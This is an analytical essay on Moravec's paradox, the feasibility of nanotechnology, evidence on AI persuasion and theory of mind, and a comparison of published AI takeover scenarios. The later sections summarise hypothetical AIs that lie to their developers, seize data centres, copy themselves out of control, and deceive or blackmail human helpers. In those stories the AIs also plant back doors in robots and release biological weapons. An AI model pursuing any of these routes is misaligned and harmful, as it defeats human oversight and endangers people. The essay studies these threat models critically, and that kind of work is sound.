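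Building the first assembler would still take a lot of hands-on laboratory work, such as cleaning surfaces, mending probe tips, and finding out why the last attempt failed, even though nanotechnology in theory turns control over matter into a design problem. The simulations did not show how difficult diamond would be to work with. Moravec's colleagues similarly found that children's blocks were harder for robots to handle than they had expected.

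Titotal guesses that assemblers are at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they ever come. He doesn't claim that they are impossible, which one group's ten months of work on one material could not show. Enthusiasts' past predictions were too early. Drexler was suggesting 2015 in the mid-1990s, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Yudkowsky also reasons that because weak forces hold the folded proteins of living things in shape, machines with strong bonds throughout should outdo bacteria as aeroplanes outdo birds. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* replies that there are several kinds of strength, and that a large diamond resists impact less well than some protein-based materials. titotal adds that a machine that has to pick things up and put them down again often needs weak forces.

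### If the example fails

Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument say that nanotechnology was only an example of what a superior intelligence might find, so refuting it doesn't reduce the danger. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* replied with an analogy. Suppose somebody warns that a lone saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever asked how, says the saboteur will blow up the boiler. If it turns out that the saboteur can't, the passengers have at least some reason to worry less. The commenter seems right, because nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's usual example and he used it as a lower bound on what an AI could do. If the example fails, he loses that lower bound, though an AI might still find another way to take over.

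Another commenter thought the slow progress of human scientists was irrelevant, and asked whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years. This commenter put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and of one based on diamond at about 5%. titotal gave a similar estimate for the diamond version, between 0 and 10%. Both said they were guessing.

titotal and the commenter disagreed about how the AI would run experiments. titotal argued that the work would go at human speed if the AI relied on people in a laboratory, and that people would have to build an automated laboratory before the AI could use one. The commenter replied that people would only do the manual work, and that an obedient nation directed by a million superintelligences might build the automated laboratory in a year or two. But an AI that commands an obedient nation already has most of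 what nanotechnology was supposed to give it. titotal made much the same point when he asked why an AI able to control people's minds would need nanotechnology.

### How soon the physical step would come

In these stories, an AI gains physical competence within days or weeks of becoming intelligent enough, however primitive robotics is at the time. This directly contradicts the robot requirement, so a robot's inability to fold a shirt should not reassure anyone who accepts the stories.

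However, all the speed in these stories comes from the assumption that the AI is vastly superhuman. Yudkowsky's week is much longer for the AI than for the people outside, and Bostrom's AI has already improved itself far beyond human ability before it acts in the physical world. An AI about as good as the best human chemists would have to wait for deliveries and repeat failed experiments too. The nanotechnology stories give no reason to expect such an AI to gain physical power quickly. We also can't infer how long people are safe from titotal's sixty years, unless nanotechnology is the only way for an AI to win. The commenter who imagined a million superintelligences thought that if nanotechnology took them ten years or more, they would probably have found better ways of taking over.

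The stories also leave little room for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger early enough for people to act. Bostrom's AI behaves well until it can no longer lose, and Yudkowsky wrote that people would have lost before they finished thinking that they should do something. By contrast, titotal thought that any attempt at nanotechnology in the near future would involve suppliers, equipment and laboratory staff, and that people who bothered to look would have a very good chance of discovering and stopping it.

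## 2020 to 2026: Language models gained social skill before robots gained dexterity

Language models gained social skill without bodies, and long before Moravec expected machines to have it. The evidence varies in quality, and the most famous early result is weaker than it first appeared.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers just before the First World War. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. Units can support another player's attack, so everyone needs allies, but no promise is binding.

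In 2022, researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Nobody told the opponents that a program was playing, and no message during the games suggested that any of them had guessed, although one voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts afterwards.

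Cicero consisted of a language model and a separate planner. The developers had trained the model on about 12.9 million messages from games that people had played online. The planner predicted what each player would do by assuming that the player wanted to maximise

U = u − λD

Here u is the player's expected value from a strategy, and D measures how far that strategy departs from what people usually do in the same position after the same conversation. The larger λ is, the more closely the planner's predictions follow what people did in the records rather than the strongest play. The planner then chose Cicero's own moves and the moves to seek from the other player. The language model wrote a message to fit that plan, and filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

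The language model therefore did little to decide what was worth saying, and Cicero might have won through its planning alone. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 24 new games, of which Cicero won 20. Human players entered their intended moves before each round of negotiation, and persuasion counted as successful if a player then switched to a move that somebody had suggested. Suggestions from people worked on other people 21.1% of the time, but Cicero's worked on people only 10.9% of the time. These rates are rough because the software that picked suggestions out of the messages made mistakes, but Cicero was clearly not the better persuader.

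The same researchers had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself and varied how much the copies could say to one another. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. People also suspected Cicero of lying roughly twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke its commitments less often than they did.

Cicero's result thus resembles Deep Blue's more than the headlines suggested. Cicero was an excellent strategist that could talk well enough to take part, and Moravec had predicted roughly that order of skills. General-purpose language models were better at talking than at strategy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which describes software for testing any language model on Diplomacy, cites a 2024 set of strategy games in which no model matched people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, sometimes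 did worse than random play.

### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Influencing people is easier for someone who can work out what they believe. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind and grade it by how many mental states a person has to keep track of. "I think that you believe it" is second-order, and "I think that you believe that she knows" is third-order. Children usually reach the second order by age four or five, and most adults can reach the fifth.

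Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven short stories for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, a peer-reviewed study mostly by Google researchers. The stories covered situations such as a marital affair and rivalry at work, and were newly written so that they could not have been in any model's training data. Each came with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters thought or felt, from the second order to the sixth, and ten about plain facts. The researchers collected 29,259 answers from people in Britain, each of whom judged one statement, and gave the same statements to five language models.

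GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements about mental states correctly, and people judged 90% correctly. People did better at the fifth order (98% to 82%), and GPT-4 scored higher at the sixth (93% to 82%). The abstract presents the sixth-order result as exceeding adult performance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The human scores use the majority answer to each statement. A majority usually does better than a typical individual, so the comparison was probably hard for GPT-4.

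The weaker models show how suddenly this ability appeared. Google's LaMDA answered "true" to everything and so scored 50%, and GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing. PaLM scored 59%, while Flan-PaLM, the same model with extra training in following instructions, scored 84%. The training did not require a robot to gather experience among people.

Answering true-or-false questions about characters in a story is very different from handling a suspicious colleague. Street and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real dialogue, and that other researchers have made models fail such tests by changing small details. Models also performed unevenly across kinds of test. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* summarises a comparison by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony but had trouble noticing faux pas. These models are now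 old, and the tests measure understanding, whereas danger depends more on the ability to influence people.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people and AI could change others' political views. The study, first released in June 2026, comes from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was randomly chosen to be a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

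All the human persuaders except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

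| Persuaders | Number | Average shift towards the position (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

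Much of the AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all groups the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. Accurate and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

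Even without its advantage in typing speed, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, which is far above the level expected from Moravec's order. Flooding a stranger with facts arguably isn't social skill, and the AI's wins could reasonably be credited to typing faster, but an AI persuading people in the real world would have no reason to slow down.

In the last experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the group that had chatted about something else, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

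The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This limits how much one conversation can change a person's politics, but a fraud victim has to stay persuaded only until they send the money.

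The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. Canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices and faces as they normally do, and nobody tested the AI against a friend or trusted colleague. The study therefore shows that AI had expert-level social skill in text by 2026, but not that it can judge the mood of a group in person.

That distinction might justify the list in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, which in January 2026 still included socializing among the things that are hard for machines. But the same paper notes that modern language models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. A machine that passes can socialize at least in writing, so the list needs to specify which kind of socializing is hard.

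### Erdil's repair

In December 2024, Erdil defended a revised version of the evolutionary-age argument. He thinks natural selection makes a skill hard to copy only if the skill is old and mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction throughout that time. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but he argues that it came under little selection pressure until human culture took off, because communicating well is not much use to an animal whose companions communicate badly. He agrees with Moravec that reasoning is too recent to be hard to copy.

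Erdil's explanation of what selection can do starts with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so it holds about 100 terabytes if one byte is enough to record the strength of each. Erdil puts the human genome, which has about three billion base pairs, at about 400 megabytes. The correct figure is about 750 megabytes, because each position can hold one of four bases and so needs two bits. The brain still holds more than 100,000 times as much as the genome, so the correction hardly affects his argument.

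A genome that small can't list the strength of every connection in the brain. Erdil concludes that it can specify only general features, such as the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that people must learn the rest during their lives. He compares evolution to the search for a network design that trains well, rather than to the training itself. This conflicts with Moravec's claim in *Mind Children* that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience, because most of that experience would not fit in the genome.

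Erdil then compares the computing and data available to brains and AI systems. He estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, which comes to between 10^23 and 10^25 over thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). Leading AI systems already used at least that much computing in 2024, and far more data than any person sees in a lifetime. He argues that if they learned as efficiently as brains do, they would already be superhuman at everything. Since they weren't, brains must have better learning methods for some tasks, and those should be the tasks for which natural selection was longest and strongest. Machines can make up for worse methods with more data, so they should first match people at tasks where selection was weak and data is plentiful, as is the case for language.

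The genome argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. A short program can generate a large, orderly pattern, so a small genome could still build useful wiring without listing every connection. A foal walks within hours of birth, which leaves it little time to learn. The claim about communication is shakier. Robin Dunbar, who co-wrote the theory-of-mind study, is known for arguing that the demands of living in groups drove the growth of primate brains. If he is right, natural selection strongly favored social skill for millions of years, and Erdil's repaired argument would predict, as Moravec's did, that machines would acquire social skill late.

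### The rule about variation

Nobody can directly measure how strongly natural selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people vary in it, since strong selection tends to make people alike. No one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers exceed the typical one, which is why they think chess is harder than walking. Under Erdil's rule, machines should take over a task earlier the wider the gap between the best and the median person after equal training.

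Applying it to jobs, he expected machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, including AI research. He expected the same for software engineering, writing novels, composing music, making digital art and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer because their work takes unusual dexterity. He thought working in person wasn't what protected them, since teachers and pharmacists also work in person but don't need that dexterity.

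By October 2026 the list has held up well for software and mathematics. AI companies report that their own models write most of their code, and models solve problems that mathematicians designed to be out of AI's reach. The forecast for science has come only partly true, because people still choose most of the questions and judge the answers. Image and music generators were already popular when Erdil wrote, so art was hardly a forecast. Management is the least convincing entry, though he expected AI to make managers more productive, not to replace them. He also expected jobs that demand perception and movement to be hard to automate. He was right about plumbers and surgeons, but driverless taxis are a partial exception.

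This is a respectable score, but Erdil had two years to watch chatbots before he made the list. The score also doesn't show that variation between people was the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that individual persuaders within the same group typically differed by only about 0.7 points, far less than the AI's lead over any group. If people with similar preparation are nearly equally persuasive, Erdil's rule puts persuasion among the late skills. Short chats with strangers may hide real differences in talent, so this is only weak evidence against the rule, but it concerns the skill that matters most here.

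### Tasks nobody writes papers about

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, Arvind Narayanan suggests that the whole pattern may come from the choice of examples. Researchers write about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing football, because they know a solution must exist. They also write about tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, because solving those is useful. Nobody has run the test he describes, which would rate a broad sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plot the results.

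AI researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. A computer can measure how bright a picture is or play noughts and crosses, and so can a child, so researchers don't publish on either. Predicting hit songs and stock prices is hard for people and machines alike, and serious researchers mostly stay away. Suppose a hundred tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Knowing that a task was hard for people would not help predict whether it was hard for machines. But if someone removed the 50 tasks that were easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that was hard for people would be easy for machines, and vice versa.

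This convincingly explains why Pinker's slogan sounds like a law. It is a weaker objection to Moravec's narrower observation about particular tasks, because selective examples can't explain why computers beat the world chess champion decades before a robot could reliably tidy a room.

Narayanan also offers his own account of what holds AI back, and doubts that reasoning is a single skill. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in small worlds with complete rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside them. Unlike a program playing chess against itself, an AI that writes millions of legal arguments gets no quick, accurate feedback on which were good. In medicine, AI is also limited by what medical science has yet to discover. He notes that these limits apply to people too and have nothing to do with biology.

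Recent progress fits the point about feedback quite well. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line or run a program to see whether it works. Progress in conversation fits it poorly, because no automatic test can determine whether a reply was tactful. Language models instead learned from text that people had already written, and their developers then paid people to rate the answers. Persuasion may be easier to score than conversation in general. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded how much each conversation changed the person's opinion, and they are keeping most of the transcripts private, partly because somebody could use them to train a more persuasive AI.

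### Four predictors compared

Together, Moravec, Erdil and Narayanan suggest four things that might predict when machines will match people at a task: how long ago the skill evolved, how much people's ability at it varies, how much data a machine can learn from, and whether a computer can easily score attempts. The table applies them to six tasks. Its dates are approximate, and several of the other entries are judgements.

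| Task | When machines matched people | Evolutionary age | Variation between people | Data to learn from | Cheap automatic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1940s–1950s | Recent | Wide | None needed | Yes |
| Chess | 1997 | Recent | Wide | Plentiful | Yes |
| Object recognition | 2010s | Very old | Narrow | Plentiful, once people had labelled photographs | Yes, given the labels |
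| Conversation in text | Early 2020s | Mixed: language recent, reading intentions old | Narrow for everyday talk | Enormous | Only for predicting the next words |
| Hacking | Mid-2020s, in part | Recent | Wide | Plentiful | Usually: the break-in works or it doesn't |
| Laundry | Not yet | Old for grasping, recent for folding | Narrow | Scarce | Little |

The evolutionary age of a skill correctly predicts how hard arithmetic, chess, hacking and laundry are for machines. It clearly fails for object recognition, which is far older than language, yet machines matched people at it first. Narayanan points out that people stopped citing computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox because performance jumped around 2012, when researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. The main ideas behind those networks date from the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*. How much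 people vary in a skill is also a poor predictor for vision, and it is a worse predictor than evolutionary age for conversation, because nearly everyone can chat.

The availability of data best explains the order in which these capabilities arrived. The only exception is arithmetic, where it doesn't really apply because engineers built the rules into the machine instead of having it learn them. Feedback explains the order almost as well and handles arithmetic better, but it doesn't explain well why conversation came before laundry. The two also work together, since a chess program can use feedback to make its own data, and a conversation program with plentiful data needs little feedback.

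However, the table covers only six tasks, and anyone who already knows the dates can fill in a doubtful entry to suit the theory. "Plentiful data" is especially easy to claim afterwards, because researchers tend to gather data for whatever they are working on. The data may therefore be as much a result of progress as a cause of it. All six are also tasks that people find interesting, so Narayanan's complaint about selection applies to the table too.

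A fairer test would use tasks on which the four predictors disagree and whose outcome nobody knows yet. Reading emotion from a live face is an old skill that most people are good at, so age and variation suggest AI will acquire it late, but the internet holds a huge amount of video, so data suggests AI will acquire it early. Running a large company is a recent skill, and people differ greatly in how well they do it, so Erdil's rule suggests AI will acquire it early. But good records of how executives decide are scarce, and the results of their decisions take years to appear, so data and feedback suggest AI will acquire it late.

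The choice of predictor also affects how reassuring clumsy robots are. If manual skill is hard because it took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, robots should lag for a long time, since nothing can change that history. If it is hard mainly because robots have too few recorded movements to learn from, companies can pay to record more. AI systems already have plenty of data and feedback for learning to hack.

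## 2019 to 2026: Takeover stories built on hacking, persuasion and human helpers

In the older takeover stories, an AI becomes far more intelligent than any person and soon builds molecular machines. Since 2019, writers have mostly told slower stories, in which AI systems rely on skills that language models acquired early, such as writing, programming and dealing with people. These systems still need somebody or something to handle physical objects, and five stories published between 2019 and 2025 differ widely on who or what does this and when.

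### Handing over control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, expected people to lose control gradually, rather than to a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. This was partly because machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. Software built to get Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't teach it to help Bob decide whether he should, because nothing provides a quick score. Christiano thought that police forces using such software would find it easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and that companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would grow richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

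Christiano also worried that training, which tries out an enormous number of possible programs and keeps the ones that perform well, could select programs that seek influence for their own ends. Such a program would perform well because that is how it gets more influence. It would earn money for its owners and give sensible advice. In time, so many institutions would run on such systems that people could not recover if many of the systems failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. Or there might be no visible disaster, and military leaders would give an order one day and find it ignored.

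The AIs in this story don't have to acquire a physical means of acting, because people have already connected software to companies, police forces and armies, where it was useful. The story therefore depends on automation more than it first appears to. The point of no return comes when people can't manage without the machines. Slow progress in robotics would delay that dependence in farming, building and repair, though much less in finance or administration. Christiano gave no dates and didn't discuss robots.

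In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, people also hand over control, but one AI plans for it. By September 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed. When OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 has been lying to them, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals.

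Agent-5 gains power through office politics and lobbying. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoided claiming that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything, because they weren't sure it could do this to a typical person. They thought their plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The plot requires much less persuasive skill than Yudkowsky's AI-box games did, since most of the officials already want to believe that the AI is safe, and China is only a few months behind. The plot also fits the later experiments on persuasion fairly well. In those experiments, AI changed people's minds more than experts did, but the effect mostly faded. An adviser whom officials consult every day can keep renewing it.

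By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones in which an AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, following Agent-5's instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the factories are producing a million robots a month. For comparison, factories worldwide installed about half a million industrial robots in all of 2024.

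Kokotajlo and colleagues justified this speed by comparing it to how quickly countries converted civilian factories during the Second World War. They estimated that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. They therefore thought a robot economy managed by superintelligence might double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the present economy. They admitted that estimating this was like asking the inventors of the steam engine how fast a car factory could reproduce itself.

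In mid-2030, a merged successor to the American and Chinese systems kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. The AI waits until robots can replace its human workers, which is close to the robot requirement. But people in the story lose their last plausible chance of staying in control at the end of 2027, a year before robots become numerous. Clumsy robots offer them little protection, because the superintelligence designs better ones.

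### Outnumbering people

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that an AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them. He summarised Bostrom's list of superpowers and then set it aside. The AI he described can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and its advantage is that it has many copies.

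The number of copies comes from the gap between the cost of training a system and the cost of running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 a second. Then

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

so the computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money and rented more computers, there could soon be billions.

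This figure depends heavily on its assumptions, which Karnofsky took from a report by Ajeya Cotra and adjusted for an AI that arrives around 2036. If each copy needed more computing power, fewer could run. Agent-4's 300,000 copies, at fifty times human speed, do the thinking of about 15 million people, a twentieth of Karnofsky's number, although OpenBrain also uses its computers for other work. Karnofsky assumed that the copies would cooperate against humanity and left the reasons for later posts.

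People could respond by switching off the servers, so Karnofsky thought the AIs would need what he called an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run computers and factories. They might recruit people by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by honestly promising to treat them better once the AIs were in charge. These helpers would rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the headquarters would look like any other business. Or the AIs could hack their developer's systems and make it look as if they were working while they used the servers for themselves. Robots might already be common by then, and if not, the AIs could have people manufacture them with hidden back doors.

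Some people doubted that an AI without a body could be dangerous. Karnofsky replied that we ought to worry if a huge, growing population of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to destroy civilisation using only the internet. This analogy works well as an argument that AIs could do damage, but less well as an argument that they could defeat humanity. People on another planet would have their own electricity, whereas the AIs would be running on computers that humans power and repair. Most of his case therefore depends on the AIs' headquarters, which would need guards, fuel and spare parts.

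He also thought a world that kept human-level AI scarce could be just as dangerous, because a single AI that escaped onto other people's computers would face little competition for those computers. He repeated the main argument in a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over even if they're no smarter than humans* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set a similar threshold in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The AI he considers outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, political or military strategy, engineering and persuasion, but not walking or grasping.

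### Bringing people down to the AI's level

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a story by Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the opposite approach to the AI's lack of a body. Clymer presented it as his worst nightmare, not a prediction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* combines a reading of the story with an interview in which he put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 40%.

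Clymer's AI, U3, works a hundred times as fast as a human expert, and later a thousand times as fast. It secretly takes control of its developer's data centres so thoroughly that people would need almost six months to repair them, too long a delay for the company with competitors so close. Foreign intelligence services steal copies, and one gets onto the internet. There it earns money from remote jobs, financial trading and scams, and builds up computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, few enough to escape notice.

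U3 still can't do physical work itself, so it founds biotechnology companies with real boards and employees, who take instructions remotely. They believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but they are making a biological weapon. Before releasing it, U3 tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up much of their weaponry.

Clymer called the weapon an "equalizer". People have soldiers, aircraft and factories, while U3 has almost nothing physical, so it destroys enough of human society to make the two sides comparable, then rebuilds industry faster than the survivors can. Its workers at this stage are members of criminal groups and cults whom it protected from the disease. Few robots exist when the attack begins, and they don't outnumber human labourers until 2031. Slow progress in robotics therefore doesn't delay the attack in this story, but it makes the aftermath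 much harder for U3.

Yudkowsky changed his own story as well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, imagined an AI called Sable that is not vastly superhuman at the start. It copies itself out of its developer's control, makes money online, and works through people who often don't know that they are helping a machine. It then causes an epidemic that kills many people. The survivors depend on AI for treatment and want robots to do the jobs of the dead, so they help build the machinery that will replace them. Sable becomes superintelligent only near the end, and gains molecular machines like those in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky and Soares were much more confident about how things would end than about this particular route.

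### Who does the physical work

| Story | How capable the AI is | How it gets resources | Who or what does the physical work | When robots enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2019) | Many systems that together outthink the people supervising them | Owners and governments give them more to do because they are useful | Businesses, police forces and armies that people have already automated | As part of ordinary automation, with no date |
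| Karnofsky (2022) | About human level, in hundreds of millions of copies | Paid work, trading, research, rented or hacked servers | Human helpers, then robots and military equipment | During the preparations for open conflict, if not earlier |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Far beyond the best humans by mid-2028 | A company and governments hand them over | Workers who have lost their jobs, then robots | 2028, about two years before the killing |
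| Clymer (2025) | Like a human expert, but 100 to 1,000 times faster | Hacked data centres, remote jobs, trading, scams | Deceived employees, then recruited followers | In large numbers only after the attack |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Not vastly superhuman at first, superintelligent later | Money made online and computers outside its developer's control | Human helpers, then survivors of the epidemic | After the epidemic, to replace dead workers |

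Biological weapons kill people in the last three stories, and Karnofsky mentions them as one of several options. They play a similar role to the assembler in the older stories, because a pathogen copies itself, so a small amount of physical work at the start can have enormous effects. A pathogen is easier to justify in a story than the assembler because we already know that living things reproduce. But people still have to do the laboratory work, and the experiments can't be rushed. In Clymer's story this is the AI's biggest delay, even though it thinks much faster than its staff.

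A weapon that kills most people also kills the workers who keep the power stations running and make spare parts for the computers. To deal with this, Kokotajlo and colleagues have the AI build its robots first, Clymer has it protect a selected workforce, and Yudkowsky and Soares have it leave many people alive. All three are possible in principle, but each adds something that could go wrong, so the physical problem largely remains in a different form. Clymer's AI, for example, would need its followers to keep working for it after seeing what it had done.

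*My response to AI 2027* (2025) calls that scenario's account of the biological step "far from the slam-dunk" it is made out to be, and asks what would happen if defenders had AI superpowers too. Clymer partly agreed. In the interview he expected some powerful AI systems to be loyal to people and others not to be, and suggested that loyal ones could watch for signs that a hostile AI was preparing an attack. He said that he was not a biologist, was very uncertain, and meant the weapon only as an example. Defenders of the nanotechnology stories also said that assemblers were only an example, and in both cases a failed example should lower one's confidence somewhat.

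The longer these preparations take, the more chances people have to notice them. Karnofsky expected warning signs but doubted that people could always stop a takeover at that point, since rebels in a civil war can start fighting very quickly once they think they can win. In AI 2027, people ignore correct warnings because so many earlier predictions of disaster were wrong. Christiano made the more worrying point that catching every small failure early might prevent the medium-sized ones that would serve as a clear warning.

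### Why the stories changed

Some writers gave their reasons. Christiano thought the sudden takeover was unlikely, but added that he would expect something closer to it if AI improved fast enough. Karnofsky wrote that many people found the idea of an AI going to war with humanity comical, and that he wanted to make it feel serious. He also said that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, so wanting a story without a vastly superhuman mind was one of his stated reasons.

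Clymer wrote that he was 22, hadn't studied biology seriously since high school, and found it hard to write a convincing plan for a mind far cleverer than his own. He thought humanity had already lost once U3 controlled the data centres, so he could have ended the story there. But he felt that this would be a "superintelligence of the gaps", in which the AI's intelligence explains whatever the author can't. He thought people wouldn't believe in a takeover until they could picture it. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly wrote that their project would lose much of its value if they just asserted that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to win.

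Language models clearly shaped the two scenarios from 2025. Clymer said that his short timelines came mainly from a trend in software tasks. Within about a year, AI agents had gone from completing half of the tasks that take a person two minutes to completing half of those that take two hours. In AI 2027, the first milestone is a superhuman programmer, and the later events follow from it. But language models can't explain the whole change. Christiano wrote his scenario in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could produce a few plausible paragraphs but was no use as a programmer or strategist.

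Criticism of nanotechnology may have influenced these writers, but this is a fairly weak inference, and none of them gave it as a reason. Titotal's essay on the failed experiments appeared in 2023, too late to have influenced Christiano or Karnofsky, although Smalley's objections were much older. The writers also did not abandon the idea as impossible. Karnofsky cited a popular account of it in a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues speculated about artificial algae that could cover the oceans in two months, and Yudkowsky and Soares moved molecular machines from the beginning of the story to the end. It seems more likely that the stories no longer needed nanotechnology than that the critics refuted it. A writer who wants to convince sceptics has good reason to leave out anything they can dispute if the plot works without it.

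### Amodei's swarm

By 2026, heads of AI companies were also describing such scenarios. In January, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It describes a powerful AI that can do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving people directions, ordering materials and directing experiments. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei compared millions of copies of this AI to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Karnofsky had made the same argument about less capable AIs.

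In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could soon take control of the internet. The same month, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* that researchers and experts increasingly found it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. Many of the security experts in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) thought AI was unlikely to take control of the whole internet.

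Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that the internet is a network of networks. Its traffic passes through millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems, so there is "no central switch to flip". It was also designed to survive the loss of any part, whether the attacker is a person or a program. This is a strong objection to the idea that agents could control everything at once, but a weaker one to the idea that they could cause widespread disruption. The organisations that use the internet are less varied than the network itself, and many of them run the same software. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

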